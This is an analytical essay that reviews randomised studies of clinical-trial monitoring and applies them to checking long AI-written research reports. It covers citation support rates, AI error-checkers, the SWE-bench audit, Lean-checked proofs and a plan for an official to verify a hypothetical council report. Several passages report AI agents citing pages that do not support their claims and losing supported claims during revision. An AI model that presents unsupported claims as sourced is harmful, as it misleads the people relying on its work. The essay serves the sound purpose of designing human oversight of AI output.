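The French study OPTIMON addressed much the same question and did not show non-inferiority. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Basel, reports that OPTIMON randomised 83 sites in 22 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, to either full on-site monitoring or monitoring that increased with the study's risk. In the second group, sites in the lowest-risk studies were visited only if a major problem came to light, so the reduced regime was lighter there than ADAMON's.

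Recruitment was poor. The trial planned to include 1,800 patients, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, but the analysis included only 759, from 68 sites. After monitoring, 40% of patients in the risk-adapted group still had a major fault in consent, eligibility, the main outcome or the reporting of serious adverse events, compared with 34% under full monitoring. The estimated relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%, which exceeded the non-inferiority margin of 11%.

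Failing to show non-inferiority does not show that partial monitoring is worse. The estimate was within the margin, and the data were compatible with anything from no loss to a loss twice the margin. With the planned number of patients, the interval would have been narrower, but it might or might not have fallen entirely within the margin.

The results of ADAMON and OPTIMON also differ less than their conclusions suggest, because the trials used different margins. OPTIMON's percentages appear to describe a relative fall in the number of patients without a major fault. Full monitoring left 66% of its patients free of major faults, so a fall equal to the 11% margin would have left 59%, and a fall equal to the 22% upper limit would have left 51%. In ADAMON, 36% of patients under extensive monitoring were free of major faults, and the upper end of the confidence interval would have reduced that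 to 29%, a relative fall of about 20%. ADAMON would therefore have failed by OPTIMON's standard too. OPTIMON's upper limit converts to about 0.60 on the logit scale, almost exactly ADAMON's margin.

These conversions are rough, because they start from unadjusted percentages and OPTIMON's measure is strict for trials in which few patients are free of faults. They do show that "non-inferior" depends on how much loss the researchers had decided to accept. A sponsor deciding whether to rely on ADAMON would do better to look at its confidence interval than at its finding of non-inferiority.

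### Annual visits or none

A third randomised comparison took place within START, an international HIV trial that compared starting treatment immediately with starting it later. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020) reports on 196 START sites. Central staff monitored all of them, and each site's own staff checked its files twice a year, which included some SDV. Monitors also visited 99 randomly chosen sites once a year, while the other 97 had no regular monitoring visits.

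| | Annual visits | No annual visits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,107 | 2,264 |
| Participants with a problem found | 134 (6.4%) | 85 (3.8%) |
| Sites with a problem found | 56 of 99 | 34 of 97 |
| Participants with a consent violation | 56 | 41 |
| Participants with a main endpoint reported late | 23 | 16 |
| Participants with another serious event reported late | 34 | 19 |

The odds ratio for finding a problem was 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). For patients who should not have been in the trial it was 12.2, though that estimate is imprecise (1.8 to 85.2). Nobody found fraud in either group.

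The ADAMON auditors counted faults that remained after monitoring, so a lower number was better. The START team, by contrast, counted problems found during the trial, so the higher number in the visited group probably means that monitors found problems that central and local checks had missed. No independent auditors examined both START groups afterwards, so the number of problems that went unnoticed in each is unknown.

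START counted an event as late if a site reported it more than six months after it happened. Visited sites had more late events, probably because monitors found old, unreported hospital admissions and life-threatening events in the notes; the visits cannot plausibly have made sites slower to report. If the sites without visits had similar patients, some of their events may never have been reported. Similarly, extensive monitoring in ADAMON seemed to turn missing reports into late ones.

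The 469 visits cost just over two million dollars. At the detection rate of the other sites, about 79 participants at the visited sites would have had a problem identified. The visits therefore exposed problems for roughly 55 more participants, at about 37,000 dollars each. The START team judged the value to their trial "limited", given the nature of the extra problems. That seems right for an HIV trial with more than 4,000 participants, where a few dozen late reports would not change the result. The same judgment would be harder to defend in a small trial of a drug with unknown side effects.

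### Two smaller comparisons

Neither of the other direct comparisons randomised sites. In the French study, which treated full SDV as its gold standard, Fougerou-Leurent and colleagues applied both full and targeted SDV to the same patients' forms, then put both versions through the same data management. Klatte reports that the two final databases differed in 1.47% of entries overall and 0.78% for key data.

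Monitors checked the key items for every patient under both methods, so those items would have matched if the checking had been perfect. The second figure, 0.78%, therefore reflects how inconsistently people check and correct the same records more than it reflects the effect of checking fewer items. The 1.47% may be too low, since a monitor looking up a key item might have noticed and corrected a mistake in another item nearby. Targeted SDV also shifted some work to data managers, who had to send the sites more queries.

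In the Japanese diabetes trial described in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*, monitors began with full SDV and source data review at sites that they and the sponsor already knew. They switched to partial checks after discussing the trial's procedures with staff and rating the site as low risk on a 17-item checklist. They then visited every three months instead of monthly. They fully checked one patient per site and, unless something serious happened, checked only consent, eligibility and a few other items for the rest. Sites new to them stayed on full checks.

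The number of corrections per patient was similar at the fully checked sites (24.3) and the partly checked ones (21.8). At the partly checked sites, more of the corrections came from monitors reviewing the data between visits, probably because there was no monthly visit where they could catch the errors first. Time on site fell from 11.99 to 9.67 hours per patient who completed the trial. The paper describes this as a 30% saving, but the reduction in hours is about 19%.

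The most useful event in the trial came when central monitoring and the checklist exposed a critical error at one of the partly checked sites. The team returned the site to full checks, found the cause and dealt with it. This shows that a switching rule can move sites back to full checks as well as away from them. The switch also complicates the paper's main claim, that full verification after the trial led to no corrections of critical data at the partly checked sites. If the analysis counted the troubled site among the fully checked ones, the partly checked group looked better because its worst site had been moved out. Because the trial was so small, the comparison is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

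### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, searched for studies of this kind up to March 2021, a month before the Japanese paper appeared. The review, summarised in Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* and reprinted in the Basel thesis, excluded retrospective comparisons and found eight eligible studies. They covered five questions, with no more than two studies on each.

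| Comparison | Studies | Main result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based or extensive monitoring | 2 | Risk ratio for a remaining major fault 1.03 (0.81 to 1.33); above 1 favours extensive monitoring | Moderate |
| Visits triggered by central monitoring, or ordinary visits | 2 | Risk ratio for finding a major fault at a visited site 1.83 (0.51 to 6.55); above 1 favours triggers | Low |
| Annual visits or none | 1 | Problems found for 6.4% of participants with visits and 3.8% without | Moderate |
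| Full SDV, or targeted or remote SDV | 2 | After targeted SDV, 1.47% of entries still differed from the fully verified data | Low or very low |
| An opening visit to every site, or only on request | 1 | No difference seen in recruitment or retention | Very low |

The first row combines ADAMON and OPTIMON, and Cochrane concludes with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring "is not inferior". That wording is stronger than the result supports, because the interval runs from a fifth fewer patients with a major fault to a third more. If 34% of patients had a fault under full monitoring, as in OPTIMON, a third more would be 45%. The pooled estimate is reassuringly close to no difference, but the result does not rule out an 11-point increase, which a sponsor might find unacceptable.

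The second row combines TEMPER with a smaller study by Knott and colleagues, in which monitors visited 21 sites of a large international trial. Statistical monitoring had picked out 12 of them. Staff in the regional offices chose the other nine because they suspected problems there despite low scores. Monitors found major or critical faults at 11 of the 12 sites and at two of the nine. In this study, statistical monitoring was much better than local suspicion at finding sites with such faults, whereas TEMPER's triggers barely distinguished between sites on its main measure. The pooled interval is wide because the two results are so different.

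The review reports some of its findings inconsistently. The detailed results give moderate certainty to the third row, but the plain-language summary rates everything except the first row as low or very low. Extensive monitoring used up to 3.4 times the resources according to the detailed results, and three to five times according to the summary. Neither discrepancy affects the main conclusion. Cochrane calls the evidence limited in quantity and quality, and the results for risk-based and central monitoring "promising".

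### Why equal results can mean different things

*Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*, a proposal for regulating academic trials in the European Union, takes the view most favourable to partial checking. It argues that extensive monitoring can use up much of a limited research budget without protecting patients correspondingly better. ADAMON supports this argument for trials of low or intermediate risk. The recheck by Andersen and colleagues is also consistent with it, since complete SDV removed errors from only about 0.25% of entries.

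ADAMON's result applies to a particular scheme, in which monitors visited every site and central monitoring supported the visits. Brosteanu and colleagues state that they did not show that sponsors can safely omit site visits. A sponsor that verified 20% of its data and changed nothing else could not cite ADAMON as support, and OPTIMON, in which the lowest-risk studies had no routine visits, gives some reason for concern about that approach.

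The two approaches may also have performed equally because neither did much good. About 60% of ADAMON's patients had a major fault after up to several years of monitoring, and these faults were no less common in later patients than in earlier ones. Brosteanu and colleagues lean towards this explanation, arguing that SDV and queries could not have prevented or repaired most of the faults.

Some of the faults behind the 60% broke a rule without defeating its purpose, because the audit manuals followed the wording of each protocol. For example, a consent form that the patient had signed but not dated counted as a major finding, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had entered a trial without knowing it. The figure therefore does not show that something went seriously wrong for three patients in five. Monitoring was still of some use, since sites had apparently corrected 69% of the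 consent faults that monitors reported.

These two explanations are compatible. Full SDV found more faults than partial SDV, but sites could do little about most of them, so the extra checking made little difference by the end. Finding more faults should help when they can still be corrected, as with a missing report or an unsigned form.

The direct comparisons provide the least evidence about rare, serious harm. ADAMON and OPTIMON left out the highest-risk trials, and the START and Japanese trials studied drugs or types of drug that doctors already knew fairly well. The studies were also too small. The ADAMON auditors examined 755 patients in one group and 863 in the other. If partial monitoring doubled the share of patients with an unreported dangerous event from 1% to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would need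 about 23,500 in each group if the share rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. Faults also tend to cluster by site, which would raise both required sample sizes by another 30 to 85% on the assumptions ADAMON's planners used.

None of the studies tested whether partial monitoring changed a trial's estimate of how well a treatment worked. Their closest evidence on harm is the count of SAEs that sites never reported, where the direction of the difference favours more checking in ADAMON and probably in START. Neither study tested reading every patient's notes for unreported events while verifying only a sample of everything else, so it is unknown how much this would reduce the difference in unreported SAEs.

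## What applies to checking long work by AI systems

People who commission long work from AI systems face much the same problem as a trial's sponsor. They receive more material than they can check by hand, from a process they did not watch. In a hypothetical example, a city council asks an AI system whether to cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. The system searches the web and writes a 60-page report with 300 claims, each citing a web page. It also writes a script that combines the results of 20 studies and estimates that the lower limit would reduce the city's 60 road deaths a year by 20%, or 12. An official must decide what to check before the council votes.

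### Matching the report to a trial

| In a trial | In the AI report |
|---|---|
| Source record | The cited page, and the tool log, an automatic record of each search, page opened and command run |
| Entry on the case report form | A cited claim |
| Source data verification | Comparing a claim with the page it cites |
| Source data review | Reading the tool log and the script to judge how the system did the work |
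| Critical data | The 30 claims that carry the conclusion, and the script |
| Central monitoring | Automatic checks of all 300 citations |
| Audit | Someone independent repeating part of the research |
| Site | No good equivalent |

The 30 critical claims are those that would change the estimate or the recommendation if false, such as the 20 study results and the number of deaths. The other 270 cover matters such as the history of speed limits.

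Checking a report's claims against the pages it cites catches errors such as a 12% fall in deaths reported as 21%. Like source data verification (SDV), it cannot show that the source itself is sound. It also misses a study that found no effect if the system read the study but left it out, because the report doesn't cite it. The tool log would show that the system had opened the page.

A cited page is a useful source record because the system did not write it. Other records are less independent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes in reports by deep research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write it up. Its annotators compare sentences with what the agent's writing component worked from: a plan, research notes written by the agent's other components, and a list of web addresses. This helps a developer find which component made the mistake. But a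 sentence can match a research note even when the note misreports the page, so the official needs to see the page.

### How often the cited page fails to support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. Software extracted each claim and its citation, opened the cited page, and asked a language model whether the page supported the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. The cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of claims.

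The method probably makes the reports look somewhat worse than they were. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the writer had not meant it to cover. The judging model also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The researchers checked 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, which would catch a badly worded instruction but gives only a rough idea of the model's error rate.

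Citation accuracy was higher in an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). At the rates found in the two studies, a report with 300 claims would contain between 18 and 183 unsupported claims. All the models tested are now at least one generation old, so current ones may do better.

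Even the lowest of these rates, 6% unsupported, is more than ten times the error rate that Andersen and colleagues found in partly verified trial data. A sponsor can leave most entries unchecked partly because so few are wrong, but the official cannot assume that errors are that rare.

Longer research may also be less accurate. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic sources stayed above 92%, so the official would not have detected the problem with a link checker.

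A system can also score well on accuracy alone by citing very little. *DeepTRACE* (2025) pairs accuracy with thoroughness, the share of valid links between statements and listed sources that the report cites. In its worked example, four of the report's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. The report could have cited ten valid links, so thoroughness is 40%.

### How many errors the checkers find

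Researchers have measured the sensitivity of AI checkers by planting errors in documents, a more direct measurement than anyone has made for trial monitors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many the systems would produce when used together.

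In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system found about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. For errors the paper calls "general issues", the best rates were 82% in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine-learning papers. Two systems built to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% in either field. The strongest systems still found 57 to 73% of the subtlest errors. Because systems differ this much, a check by an AI is of little value unless someone has tested that AI on the kinds of errors it needs to find.

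*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms too. Its checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

Human reviewers set a low standard for checking long work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the faults that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. People wrote those manuscripts, so the trials cannot show whether reviewers would be more suspicious of an AI report or less careful because its prose is fluent.

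An experiment on AI reviewers supports checking critical items first. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed short AI-written briefs about companies' accounts and could look up a limited number of lines in the original statements. The table shows how many errors it found in 25 defective drafts at each limit.

| Look-ups allowed | Defective drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
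| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A random look-up would have picked the defective line 15% of the time, so the model's first choice was about twice as good as chance. Each later look-up added only about eight or nine percentage points, so choosing well helped most at the start. Catching every defect still required checking every line. The test used one model and 25 drafts per limit, and the official's 300 claims are much harder to search than a few lines of accounts.

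### Why a targeted sample gives no overall rate

If the official reads the 30 most suspicious-looking claims and finds that 15 are wrong, she cannot conclude that half the report is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to measure their models. A model writes code for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had material faults. Of these, 49 had tests that required details the problem description did not, 26 had tests for features it did not mention,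 and seven had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because its model often failed them. A test that rejects correct code makes models fail, so this was an efficient way to find faulty problems, but it provides little information about the other 362. The rate for the full set could be anywhere from 16.4% (82 out of 500), if none of those 362 has a fault, to 88.8%, if all of them do. The true rate is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, but the audit cannot establish how near.

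It would also have missed most tests with the opposite fault, which is accepting wrong code. Such a test makes a problem easier, so models usually pass and the problem stays out of the sample. The equivalent in the official's report is a false claim that sounds reasonable.

A random sample of the other problems would fix this. Suppose engineers had reviewed 60 of the 362 and found faults in three (5%). They could then estimate that about 18 of the 362 were faulty, bringing the total to about 100 of the 500, or 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the full set would be about 17% to 26%.

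NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public problems. The 30% covers the whole public set, whereas the 59.4% covers only problems that were hard for a model, so the two figures don't show that SWE-bench Pro is twice as good.

The audit also shows that careful reviewers can miss many serious faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from 500 problems that had each passed independent review by three experts. At least 82 of them had faults that the auditors later judged serious.

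### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics allows a stronger check than comparing claims with their sources. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's model then wrote a Lean version of each argument.

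The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that had posed about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

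A proof without a Lean version needs an expert to check it. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), when it published attempts at ten research problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct and accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong.

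OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

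After one day, somebody had found a fatal error in three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. This figure is not comparable to the error rates in trial data, although it is close to them, because it counts only the errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. To measure how error rates differ between proofs with and without Lean versions, mathematicians would have to referee a random sample of each.

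Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to compare it with the written proof it was translated from. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written proof wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0. The chatbot produced a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was still wrong.

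Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One bound in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest bound in the Lean code requires five, so the code proves something weaker at that point. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

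The council's script needs the same care. If the official runs it again and gets 12 deaths, she has confirmed the arithmetic, but not that the report describes the script correctly. The report might state that the script leaves out studies published before 2010, while the code leaves out those before 2000. She would have to read both to notice the difference.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

The October release also overwhelmed the people best able to check it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

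Software provides more systematic evidence. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company that had set out to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of them.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
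|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If the baselines match, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold, from 11% to 99% of the earlier total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

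Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of quick follow-up fixes rose. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before the change can be reversed, and He et al. warn that both measures can miss defects and that hard-to-maintain code may take longer to cause trouble.

At this company, human checking became less thorough as the volume grew. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, which is close to what the FDA asks of a monitoring plan. They did not test whether deciding this in advance leaves fewer defects.

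### Where the comparison fails

Central statistical monitoring compares sites that make errors more or less independently. One model wrote all 60 pages of the council's report, so if it tends to turn "up to 20%" into "20%", it will probably do so in every chapter, and no chapter will stand out. A second model may make the same error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. The errors of Litvak's systems overlapped less, which is a reason to use checkers from different developers.

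The official can find repeated errors by checking a small sample. If the same error affects half the claims, five claims chosen at random have a 97% chance of including at least one that contains it.

The system can also write its own source records. Fabricated patients passed SDV when the same people wrote the notes and the form. Similarly, a research note and a report by the same model can agree on something that no page supports, even without any intention to deceive. The official should open the cited pages herself and check what the model did using a log that the surrounding software kept where the model could not edit it, not the model's own account.

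A trial's control group limits the effect of random errors, though errors can still shift an estimate, as with tumour response in the British cancer trial. The report has no such comparison group. If the city really has 40 road deaths a year and the report gives 60, the estimate of lives saved rises from eight to 12. Random errors would partly cancel only among the 20 study results.

Finally, some AI work depends on every step being right. One wrong blood-pressure reading among 6,000 hardly affects a trial's result, but one wrong sign invalidated three mathematics papers. If each step of a 20-step argument has an independent 99% chance of being correct, there is only an 82% chance that they all are. Checking a random fifth of the steps would miss a single false one 80% of the time. Most of the report doesn't depend on every detail in this way, and its chapter on history could contain ten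 mistakes without affecting the vote. But the estimate of 12 deaths does depend on a series of steps, so the official should check all of them.

### Why not check everything automatically?

Unlike patients' notes, the council's sources are mostly public web pages, so software can open all 300 and compare them with the claims at little cost. On this view, the official has no reason to check only some of them.

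The argument is right for citations. The high error rate makes it stronger, because automatic checks are more useful when there are more errors to find. Suppose 23% of the 270 ordinary claims lack support, as with the best model that Onweller and colleagues tested. A checker that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would flag 56 claims, 50 of them correctly.

But the checker would leave 12 unsupported claims among the 214 it had not flagged. It could not open pages behind a paywall, and it would not detect a missing study. Someone would also have to review the claims it flagged. Checking every citation by machine would replace checking a sample, but the official would still have to choose where to spend her own time.

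*Counting the Bandages* gives a simple way to decide when more checking is worthwhile. Its reviewer was told to count a look-up as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. Checking every line took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 27 in 600 drafts (4.5%) had an error. If the official needs five minutes to check an ordinary claim, and a missed error would take her an hour to correct, checking by hand is worthwhile when more than 5 in 60 claims (8.3%) are wrong. At 23%, she should check them all. After the automatic check, about 5.6% of the unflagged claims are wrong, so she can leave those unchecked. The result depends on her guess about how much time to count for a missed error, and that figure is far higher for critical claims.

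### A checking plan for the report

The plan below uses these assumptions and allows ten minutes for each critical claim. The last column shows how much of the support for each check comes from evidence on AI work and how much is inferred from trials.

| Check | Amount | Official's time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open every cited page afresh and have models from two developers compare it with the claim | All 300 claims; the official reads the 56 flagged ordinary ones | 4 h 40 min | Partly tested: pooling AI checkers found more planted errors, but in papers by people |
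| Read the cited page | All 30 critical claims | 5 h | Partly tested: an AI reviewer's chosen look-up beat a random one in short briefs |
| Read the cited page for a random sample | 40 of the 214 unflagged claims | 3 h 20 min | Inference from trials and sampling theory |
| Read the log, rerun the script and compare the code with the description | The whole script, and the log for critical claims | 2 h | Inference, though the Navier–Stokes mismatch shows the need |
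| Search for contrary studies before looking at the report's sources | One search | 2 h | Inference, prompted by the omissions that every checker missed |
| Repeat the automatic checks on each new version | All claims | Only for new flags | The risk is tested: agents lost supported claims when revising |

This plan takes 17 hours, compared with 31.5 hours if the official read the cited page for every claim and did the other checks. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole. Testing it would require a randomised comparison like ADAMON that randomises AI reports instead of trial sites.

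The official uses the random sample to decide whether 17 hours is enough. If four or more of the 40 claims are unsupported, the estimated rate is at least 10%, above the 8.3% limit, and she checks the other 174. If 12 of the 214 claims were still wrong, this rule would make her check the rest unnecessarily about one time in six. If a fifth were wrong, it would make her check the rest more than 97% of the time. She should read the pages for the sampled claims without seeing the automatic checkers' results, so that she also learns what they miss.

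When an error is in a critical claim, the official should look for its cause and check for the same fault elsewhere, as the FDA asks sponsors to do across sites. For example, if the system took one study's result from a press release, the official can check the log to see whether it did the same for the other 19.

Corrections need checking too, because they can introduce errors, as queries can in a trial. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how well research agents revise their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations. The official should therefore ask the system to change only the faulty passages, compare the two versions, and reread any critical claim whose wording or source has changed.
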